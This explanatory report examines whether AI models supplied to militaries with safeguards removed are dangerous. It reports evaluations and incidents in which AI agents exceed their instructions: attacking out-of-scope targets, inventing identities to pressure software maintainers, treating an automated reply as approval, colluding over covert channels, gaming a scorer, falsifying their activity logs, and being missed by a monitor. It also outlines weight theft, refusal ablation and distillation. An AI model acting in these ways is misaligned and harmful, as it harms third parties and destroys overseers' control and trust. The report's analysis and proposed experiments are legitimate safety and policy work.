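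### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and compared it with two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI ran the security test in a simulation that put no live systems at risk, and switched off Astra's cyber classifiers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results.

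A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people rely on. Astra completed one on targets outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs, Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. During these attacks, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

AISI then repeated the test with clearer instructions, which limited Astra to a list of local systems. It still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so vague instructions can't be the whole explanation.

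Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is an improvement, but an officer who told a subordinate to use their judgment would not expect them to attack a third party. Agency staff who approve requests in a hurry could easily send equally vague replies.

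Astra looks much better in OpenAI's own tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes OpenAI's launch announcement for omitting the independent findings, though the system card included them.

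Both results could be right. OpenAI based its simulation on its own coding work, most of which presumably has nothing to do with hacking, whereas AISI used what it had learned from earlier incidents to look for behavior that models had already shown. The 29.2% therefore isn't an estimate of how often Astra misbehaves in general. But AISI's test is probably more relevant to a military cyber unit, which would give the model the kind of work on which it did worse.

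AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, since Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were fake. AISI concludes from the transcripts and earlier incidents only that Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

### The 122 runs on the live internet

One of those earlier incidents happened at AISI in July 2026, while the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models, with the developers' cyber classifiers off and access to the real internet on. The models were supposed to use the internet to download tools. In 10 of the runs, they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations or through real outside services.

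| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

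The Mythos 5 runs in the table were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. That agent also left public messages, accounts and files for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. With a slightly different start, the number could have been much lower or higher, so the table does not establish a failure rate of about one in five for Mythos 5.

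AISI made some mistakes in setting up the test. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, but not what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet. AISI writes that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told this.

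Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, finds it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets, given open internet access and disabled classifiers. The internet access explains how the agents could reach real people, and the disabled classifiers help explain why nothing stopped them, but neither explains why a model trying to solve a puzzle would invent several people to pressure a stranger. Five other models ran under similar conditions without doing anything of the kind, though some of them may have been less capable.

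AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional. If it thought everything was fictional, its conduct is weaker evidence that it was willing to hurt anyone. An agency would still have a serious problem, because a model that mistakes a real target for a practice one does the same damage as one that attacks knowingly.

### The Hugging Face break-in

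The largest incident of this kind also happened in July 2026, during a test at OpenAI. Between July 11 and July 13, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The agents gained administrator-level control of some of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. These details are from OpenAI's August technical report.

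The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had intended to isolate them from the internet and from each other. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together on large projects. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

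Many of the agents involved had impossible tasks, because the vulnerability they were supposed to use could not be exploited. They looked for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and that agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. They also researched how to falsify records of their own activity. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale.

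OpenAI had clearly reduced the safeguards. It ran the test without the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic review systems that it uses in its products. It is less clear whether OpenAI had also trained the models to refuse less. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", which could mean only that it had removed the software and instructions around them. The model that did most of the damage was also an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so its training may have differed from that of a public model in other ways.

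Events two months earlier make the missing cyber safeguards look less important. On May 8, during a training run, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete but blocked access to the online files it needed. Though nobody had asked it to hack anything, the agent tried to break into an internal software service to reach the files, and failed. Later, other agents with missing files used the same service to leave notes asking for help, which became the first shared message board. An impossible task and a model trained to persist seem to have been enough to start the behavior. Reduced refusals might have made it worse, but a government user could run into the same problem on an ordinary task, such as filling in a logistics spreadsheet.

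OpenAI says its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. METR did not check this claim because confirming OpenAI's report was outside the scope of its investigation. Detection alone might not have been enough. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity by agents, but the responders on duty advised that there was no need to stop the run.

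METR's evidence is good but incomplete. The three investigators examined reasoning and actions from about 1,300 agent runs, far too much to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it disclosed any important removals there. The investigators also looked mostly at July 7–13, so the account of May and June comes only from OpenAI.

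A classified network is probably harder to escape than OpenAI's research environment was, so an agent that left its assigned area would have more trouble reaching outside companies. But it would already be on a network that holds secret files, possibly alongside agents working for other units.

### What the classifiers would have stopped

Anthropic has come closest to comparing the same behavior with and without a safeguard. It had four incidents between January and July 2026, all in cybersecurity tests without the safeguards that its released models have. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but they had left the connection open by mistake. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.

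Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software, and fifteen real systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers later edited the evidence to make it clearer that the setting was real, and reran the model from points in the record. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

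Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the site and the name matched. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This is encouraging for ordinary customers, but in a military deployment, standing instructions could state that the users are authorized, and the model might then treat a reachable target as an approved one.

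Anthropic also tested its existing safeguards on the records of the incidents. The cyber classifiers on the public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and the classifiers that check autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. A separate monitor that reviews the model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

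These results show that classifiers can be very useful, and they suggest what a customer loses without them. Claude Gov, for example, has a monitor that can't block anything. But the results don't show that switching off the classifiers made Claude behave recklessly. Classifiers don't change a model's weights, so the public version presumably had the same tendency, though a filter would usually have caught the resulting behavior.

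Further training seems to have made the models themselves less prone to severely harmful actions. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks better training environments explain the drop, though it could not identify a single cause. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so the 30% could overstate the danger. Even so, an agency that keeps an old model because replacing it is slow may be keeping one that is more likely to act harmfully.

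AISI's newest published test measures skill rather than obedience. In Zero Energy, a simulation of a well-defended company network, the testers disabled the models' safeguards and told them to gain control of the research systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while Sol always failed. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. A setup error put the models further inside the network than AISI had intended, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no human defenders were watching. With those qualifications, the results show roughly what a cyber unit would gain from an Astra model with its safeguards off.

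### War games

In a war game, the researcher gives a model the role of a national leader or adviser, describes a crisis and records what it chooses. The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024). In each 14-day simulation, the same model ran eight imaginary countries and chose their actions from a list that ranged from sending a message to launching a nuclear attack. All five models tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

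One of the five models, GPT-4-Base, was pretrained but did not get the safety training that OpenAI gave the public GPT-4. It was the most unpredictable and violent, and it explained a nuclear attack by writing "We have it! Let's use it."

A base model lacks nearly everything that post-training adds, including most of the habit of following instructions. In another case, GPT-4-Base justified its decision with the opening text of *Star Wars*. These results are a good reason not to put a raw base model in charge of a country, though no military has proposed doing so. They don't show what happens when a developer removes only the safeguards, because a government variant that refuses less would still have the rest of its post-training.

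Later studies mostly used ordinary, safety-trained models, and still found escalation. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. An American planning staff would want to know about this difference, which counting refusals would not reveal.

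Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, found much more nuclear use in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes became less violent, but none chose to give way. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

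GPT-5.2 is also the model that answered only 4.2% of the EdgeRunner veterans' questions. Its training made it decline to explain how insurgents plan ambushes but did not stop it from using nuclear weapons in a game. Models refuse requests that look forbidden, and a crisis simulation doesn't look forbidden, so little in the game would have triggered a refusal. Keeping refusals intact would probably do very little to prevent escalation.

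These games have serious weaknesses as predictions. Players know that nobody dies, and a model may produce nuclear strikes because the fiction and strategy books in its training data are full of them. The designer also decides which moves exist and what they can lead to. Payne's rules, for example, included accidents that could make an action more violent than the model had chosen. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) substantially reduced escalation by making two simple, non-technical changes to the design of an earlier war-game study. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. Their result at least shows that a model's conduct in a war game depends heavily on the game's setup, and the same is probably true of a planning tool at a headquarters.

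Human players escalate too, so a fair comparison needs officers and officials playing the same game under the same rules. Most of the studies don't include such a comparison.

### The experiment nobody has published

None of these tests used a known government variant, and most either changed several things at once or had no comparison. AISI compared Astra with Sol while both lacked classifiers, so the gap between 29.2% and 6.3% reflects a difference between the two models. The contrast with the five models that caused no trouble in AISI's July runs also reflects differences between models. The Hugging Face agents ran on an unusually persistent model with reduced safeguards, were given impossible tasks, and could talk to hundreds of other agents. No second group of agents went through the same week with the safeguards on. The tests are strong evidence that capable models sometimes exceed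 their orders, but very weak evidence that removing refusals or classifiers makes them do so.

A matched experiment would test several versions made from one capable model, using the same tasks, tools, time and instructions for each.

| Version | Trained refusals | Classifiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public model | Intact | On |
| Public model without screening | Intact | Off |
| Model fine-tuned on openly authorized military requests | Reduced | Off |
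| Model after refusal ablation | Reduced | Off |
| Model fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless text | Intact, if the training leaves them alone | Off |

Comparing the public model with and without screening would measure the classifiers' effect. Any further training might change a model's behavior, so the version trained on harmless text is needed to tell whether the military examples caused a change.

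The tasks would have to include some that both a cautious and a compliant model will accept, such as the spreadsheet with missing files. Otherwise the public model would look safer partly because it declined to start. A model that refuses to attack a practice network can't go outside it, but its refusal doesn't show that it would have stayed inside if it had accepted. For the same reason, the researchers would have to record what a model attempted before a classifier blocked it, as well as what it achieved.

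Only half of the tasks should be solvable within the permitted limits, since impossible tasks contributed to both the AISI and the Hugging Face incidents. The prompts should sometimes state the limits clearly and sometimes leave them vague. Everything would have to run on a sealed network with live monitoring, and each run should be isolated so that one agent's notes can't affect the next run.

The experiment would be affordable. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between Sol and Astra, at the usual standard of statistical significance, the researchers would need about 40 runs of each version. Detecting a smaller change, such as a rise from 6% to 12%, would take about 350 runs of each. At the price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, 350 runs of each of the five versions would cost about $294,000. By comparison, METR used roughly $400,000 of API credits to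 investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic could make the first comparison with models it already has, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different screening. Changing a closed model's refusals requires the developer's cooperation. EdgeRunner AI could run a smaller version with its own models, though a model with 20 billion parameters may not be capable enough to cause problems this serious.

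The researchers could also have the same versions play a war game, with serving officers playing the same scenarios as a baseline. They could count nuclear strikes, and they could have a superior order a halt partway through the crisis and record how many models and how many officers obey.

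## Whether these models make dangerous capability easier to steal or copy

A government variant that behaves well for its own users could still do harm in someone else's hands. The argument that supplying such models spreads dangerous capability goes like this:

1. A government variant contains something that a thief could not easily add to an ordinary model.
2. Supplying the variant to an agency creates more copies of it or gives more people access to it.
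3. Criminals or foreign governments can get hold of some of those copies or some of that access.

The lack of refusals greatly helps a thief who has only a stolen login, but adds little for one who has the model's weights.

### Stolen weights

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers, free of the developer's classifiers, monitoring and usage terms. The research organization RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, explains that a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND estimated that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights.

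Trained refusals are the one safeguard that comes with the weights, and they are weak. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) notes that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. A thief could perform refusal ablation with Heretic, a software library that automatically searches for suitable edits. FitzGerald and colleagues did this to their military model using the library's default example prompts.

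A stolen variant that merely refuses less is therefore only slightly more dangerous than a stolen copy of the public model. It saves the thief some work and avoids some of the accuracy loss that ablation tends to cause. Nearly all of the danger comes from the frontier-level ability that both models have.

Extra skill is much harder to add. If a developer had spent months training a variant to write exploits, a thief would need the training data, expertise and a lot of computing power to reproduce it. Vincent's September 2026 article on Claude's replacements refers to "military-tuned frontier AI models", which could mean anything from new skills to a more military tone. The strengths Anthropic advertised for Claude Gov, such as reading intelligence documents, would help a foreign spy agency but wouldn't help a criminal much. The first premise is therefore weak for the variants outsiders know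 about, but could be strong for one trained on offensive work.

### Stolen logins

A thief with only a login can't edit the weights, so whatever safeguards the model has still apply. Stealing an account for a public model is rarely worth the trouble, since anyone can open one, but an account for a government variant gives the thief a model that already answers some requests a public model would refuse. Someone who got into the account of the analyst who asks about ambushes could ask how to stage an ambush and get the same direct reply.

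A stolen password for a classified network is useless from outside, because the thief also needs a terminal on that network or help from someone who has one. GenAI.mil has far more accounts to steal, but there is no sign that its models refuse less than the public ones. The most exposed accounts may be those of civilian customers with access to models like Claude Mythos 5.1, who presumably connect over the ordinary internet. RAND lists several common ways to get such credentials, including tricking employees and finding exposed passwords.

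The operator can cut off a thief's access to a stolen account, which is impossible once the thief has the model's weights. But a thief with enough time could use the account for distillation, training another model on the first one's answers. Refusals hinder this because they contain nothing about the skill the thief wants to copy. An account with few refusals is therefore more useful both for using dangerous skills and for copying them.

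US officials think that large-scale distillation is already happening. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's technology. The accusation doesn't concern a government variant. RAND recommends limiting how many queries one set of credentials can make, which would slow distillation but might also frustrate analysts who have many reports to read.

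### Secrets inside the model

In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* bases its account on an MIT Technology Review article that cites a US defense official. Models on classified networks could already use classified documents to answer questions, but they hadn't been trained on them.

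Under the plans, training on classified data would take place in accredited data centers. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon would first test how well models did with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. There seems to be no public information on whether the classified training has begun.

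If it goes ahead, the first premise becomes much stronger. The weights would contain traces of surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, so anyone who stole the model would also get some of that intelligence, which they could not recreate with any amount of computing power.

It's hard to predict how much of its training data a model could reveal. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, writes that the right prompts could reveal the contents of any file a model was trained on. That is probably too strong, since models tend to retain some passages almost word for word and others only loosely. But an agency would struggle to find out in advance which passages a model had retained.

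Secrets could also leak without any theft. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warns that a model shared by the whole Defense Department could reveal information to staff without the right clearance, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gave German the example of an Iraq specialist who asks for the real names of American agents somewhere in Asia. Intelligence agencies normally prevent this by showing people only the secrets they need for their jobs, a practice called compartmentalizing.

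An agency could train the model to refuse such questions, but it would then rely on refusals to protect its most sensitive secrets, and it may have bought the model because it rarely refuses. It could instead train a separate model for each compartment. This would keep the Iraq specialist from getting the Asian names, but it would create more models for someone to steal.

Retrieval avoids most of these problems. The agency keeps its documents in libraries separate from the model, and an analyst's clearance determines which ones the system can search. When she asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf, the system finds the relevant reports and passes them to an ordinary model, which uses them to write the answer. Such systems often delete the exchange when the session ends. The secrets are never stored in the model's weights, so stealing the weights would not reveal them. A thief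 with the analyst's login could read only the documents she can.

Raymond runs a company that prepares documents for these libraries, so he has a commercial reason to prefer retrieval, but his point about compartments still seems right. Training may give better results for some tasks, such as recognizing a pattern across thousands of old reports, which is presumably why the Pentagon is interested in it. The unclassified ChatGPT Mil takes the cautious approach of keeping users' data within its own environment and not training on it, according to Fortune (2026).

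### More copies and more people

Supplying a model to an agency usually puts its weights in at least one more data center, and can also involve other companies. German reports that Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, whose software platforms and cloud services hosted it. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes going through vendors that have access and targeting extra copies that are less secure. The Pentagon's move from one supplier to several has probably put more companies' weights on its networks.

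The number of users is a poor measure of the risk that the weights will be stolen or copied. An officer who uses the model through a chat window can't copy the weights any more easily than a member of the public can. Some of the much smaller group of engineers who install and update the model and maintain the servers may be able to. The 32 experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, but disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some thought a company had to cut the number to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

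The size of frontier models makes them harder for an insider to steal. RAND says they take up terabytes, and one of its proposed defenses is hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. At a limit of one megabyte per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days, even if the thief used the whole connection. The experts disagreed about these limits too, and some thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

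Small models on field devices have no such protection. A model with 24 billion parameters, like EdgeRunner AI's 2025 test version, fits into about 12 gigabytes if each parameter takes four bits, so a memory stick could hold it. An enemy who captured a soldier's laptop might get the whole model at once, unless the laptop was locked and its disk encrypted.

Losing a model like this would probably do little harm, because anyone, including the enemy, can download the open-weight models that EdgeRunner AI starts from. Whoever captured the laptop would also get the company's extra training and any documents and past questions stored on it, and those files might well be worth more than the model. A captured laptop would be a much bigger problem if the model had been trained on secrets or came from a closed frontier developer. OpenAI has promised to keep its models off edge devices, which rules out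 losing them this way.

### How secure the weights are

RAND proposes five security levels for model weights. It defines each level by the attackers it should be able to stop, and each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept on servers and off local devices |
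| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

A model on a soldier's laptop does not meet SL2, the second of RAND's five security levels for model weights, though this hardly matters if the weights are already public. Classified networks should protect weights much better because they are isolated and their users are cleared. RAND's measures for SL5, the highest level, include protection equivalent to that for top-secret compartmented information.

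But this is only one measure among many, and RAND concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". The current attempt to define SL5 in detail is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They belong to a nonprofit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attack by roughly 1,000 highly skilled people working over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

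The draft would put the weights in enclaves, specially isolated parts of an already isolated network. Only approved code could run there, and a physical limit on outgoing data would make it hard to remove the weights even if the other defenses failed. Thiergart and colleagues borrow many of their building requirements from the rules for rooms where the US government handles its most sensitive secrets. They describe their staff vetting as the strongest approximation of government clearances that is feasible in the private sector. An intelligence agency therefore already has some of the protections that AI companies would have to imitate.

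Other requirements in the draft are as hard for an agency to meet as for a company. Commercial AI chips don't yet have all the protection that SL5 requires, and their makers generally don't design them to withstand physical attacks. A classified data center that uses the same chips has the same weakness, although its guards and walls partly compensate. Thiergart and colleagues plan to compare their requirements with the Pentagon's Impact Level 6 in a later version of the draft. Until someone makes that comparison, outsiders can't tell from a Level 6 rating alone which of RAND's levels a deployment meets.

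Agencies with strong security have also lost important secrets. RAND includes breaches at several US intelligence agencies among its examples of severe breaches, and cites press reports that WikiLeaks obtained the CIA's hacking tools. The closest precedent is probably WannaCry, malicious software that spread in 2017 by using an exploit widely attributed to the National Security Agency. According to RAND, it infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. A stolen model that could write new exploits might be worse, because software makers can fix the flaw behind one exploit but can't fix in advance every flaw the model might find.

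Still, the copy on a classified network may be better protected than the developer's own copies. The speaker in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centers and weights, said that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief has a 10% chance each year of stealing a model from its developer and a 1% chance of stealing it from a classified network. If the two risks are independent, supplying the agency raises the total chance of theft only from 10% to 10.9%.

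This reasoning fails if the agency's copy has secrets or skills that the developer's copies lack, because a thief who wants them has to attack the agency. It also fails if a contractor working between the developer and the agency keeps a badly protected copy.

It is not very clear who is responsible for protecting these models. The Pentagon's Emil Michael said in June 2026 that AI companies had a responsibility to safeguard their models against exploitation (Stassis, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, 2026). A company can do this on its own servers, but it can do much less for a copy on a classified network that it can't see into, where the agency and its contractors control the security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies can't reach SL5 without the government even for their own copies, partly because each extra layer of security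 costs them more while most of the benefit goes to the public.

### Spread between states

Foreign armed forces can get a model for military use without stealing one. Researchers linked to China's military built a tool on Llama, which shows that a license does little to restrict a government that has no reason to obey it. The tool isn't evidence that Chinese units were using the model in the field.

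The Chinese military now has less need for American open models. GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when AISI tested it, comes from a Chinese company, and so do DeepSeek V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3. China's armed forces very likely use models like these, and they could presumably ask the developers for help adapting them.

These models also refuse very little cyber work. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but AISI's testers got around this by trying again a few times. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated network. Any government can download a model that helps with hacking, so a Pentagon model's lower refusal rate wouldn't add much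 to what is already available. But other governments can't download a model as capable as the best closed ones.

Sharing these models with American allies creates less risk than it might seem. When Meta allowed allied governments to use Llama for defense, it created no new danger of theft, because the weights were already public. Any allied analysts who use closed American models through Maven can't copy the weights, because they have access only as users. The risk would grow if a developer let an ally host its own copy of a closed variant, because the weights would be only as safe as that country's networks.

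### How long a stolen model's advantage would last

The value of a stolen closed model depends on how soon an open-weight model of similar ability appears. AISI estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) puts the gap for AI in general at four to eight months, based on other organizations' data.

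In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the long attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier in cybersecurity even when it was new. DeepSeek V4-Pro is therefore probably more than seven months behind the frontier on long attacks.

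The gap may also be wider for the most capable closed models. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3, released in July, was better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average progress through The Last Ones, out of 32 steps | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
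| Exploits giving full control to run code, out of 41 tasks | Not reported | 0 | 20 on average |

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that no publicly evaluated model had solved any part of Irregular's test of long cyber operations at the end of 2025. Closed models solved some of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later. But the best closed models were still much more reliable than Kimi K3 over long operations, and an attacker would care most about that reliability.

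A thief who stole a frontier model on the day of its release might therefore have roughly half a year before anyone could download a comparable one, and perhaps longer after a large jump in capability. AISI treats this period as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix their weaknesses. A hostile state with a stolen copy could use the same months to attack, without classifiers blocking its requests or the developer monitoring its use.

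The advantage would be smaller if the agency's model was old. If nobody had updated the Claude Gov that the Pentagon got in March 2025, and the gap of six to 10 months applied, open models would have caught up with it in cybersecurity between September 2025 and January 2026. Agencies replace software slowly, so a model stolen from a classified network might be no better than a free one.

A better open-weight model still wouldn't know secrets such as the names of American agents, so a variant trained on intelligence reports would stay valuable until the reports were out of date. Training methods can stay valuable even longer. If a developer found an unusually good way to train a model for offensive cyber work, a spy who learned the method could apply it to each new open-weight model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on some technical insights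 in a brief conversation, whereas weights are a single large file that security staff can monitor.

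## Who may limit military use: the developer or the government

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over what authorized users may do with an AI model and who gets to decide.

The Pentagon wants its suppliers to accept a clause allowing "all lawful purposes", which officials also call "any lawful use". Under this clause, a supplier can't prohibit the military from using a model for anything the law allows. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but wanted its contract to keep excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which pick out a target, decide that it meets the conditions for an attack, and strike without a person's approval.

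Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed on more than their public statements suggested. Neither disputed that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The two sides disagreed about whether a company can attach conditions to its product and remain a supplier, and about what the government may do to a company that insists on those conditions.

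### The Pentagon's argument

In April 2026 Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander in chief and the Department of War, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Voters choose the president and Congress, and courts can overrule both, but nobody outside Anthropic chose its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The argument for letting the government decide is most persuasive in an emergency. In a court declaration, the Pentagon's Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two limits. A commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to respond, and secrecy rules might stop her from explaining why she is calling. Only Michael's side of this meeting is public, and the district court found no evidence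 that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. Allowing exceptions by phone is also more flexible than allowing none. But any limit that could delay an urgent decision carries a risk, even if officers rarely run into it.

Contract terms also need interpretation. "Mass surveillance" could begin at a thousand people or at a million. If the company decides where it begins, an officer may not know whether the contract allows an operation until somebody objects.

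The Pentagon's position rests on two weak assumptions: that the law already covers what these models can do, and that someone outside the department can enforce it. In practice the department's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and outsiders may never see their reasoning on a classified program. A supplier might also worry about how much risk the department will accept. A January 9, 2026 strategy memo, quoted in the forum post *When the court said Orwellian*, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

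### Anthropic's argument

Amodei gave Michael a separate reason for each exclusion. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that AI makes things possible that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote existing law. Suppose an agency lawfully holds scattered records of where a million Americans traveled, what they bought, and whom they called. If an analyst needs an hour to build a profile of one person, profiling everyone would take 500 analysts a year, so the agency profiles only people it has some reason to suspect. A model could profile all million in days. The agency would hold the same records, but a shortage of analysts would no longer limit whom it profiles.

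Anthropic's reason for limiting Claude's use in autonomous weapons was that it believed Claude could not yet do the job reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of "how these particular models behave", including how they fail. The cyber tests of 2026 support him on this point. Anthropic's own Mythos 5 mistook a real target for a simulated one, and a weapon that made the same mistake could kill people.

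However, knowing a product's faults doesn't obviously entitle its maker to decide how the buyer uses it. A company that makes artillery shells tells the army how many will fail to explode, and the army decides whether to fire them. Anthropic could have given the Pentagon its test results and let it decide. The comparison is imperfect because an army can fire a few thousand shells and count the duds, whereas a language model may fail only in situations that nobody thought to test. The reliability argument would also no longer apply if models became dependable enough, but the surveillance argument would get stronger as they improved.

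Anthropic's third reason was that giving up the two limits would contradict its "deeply held values". This is a good reason for a company to turn down a sale, but a weaker one for a government to accept the company's terms, since another company's values might rule out something most voters want.

### Objections to letting companies decide

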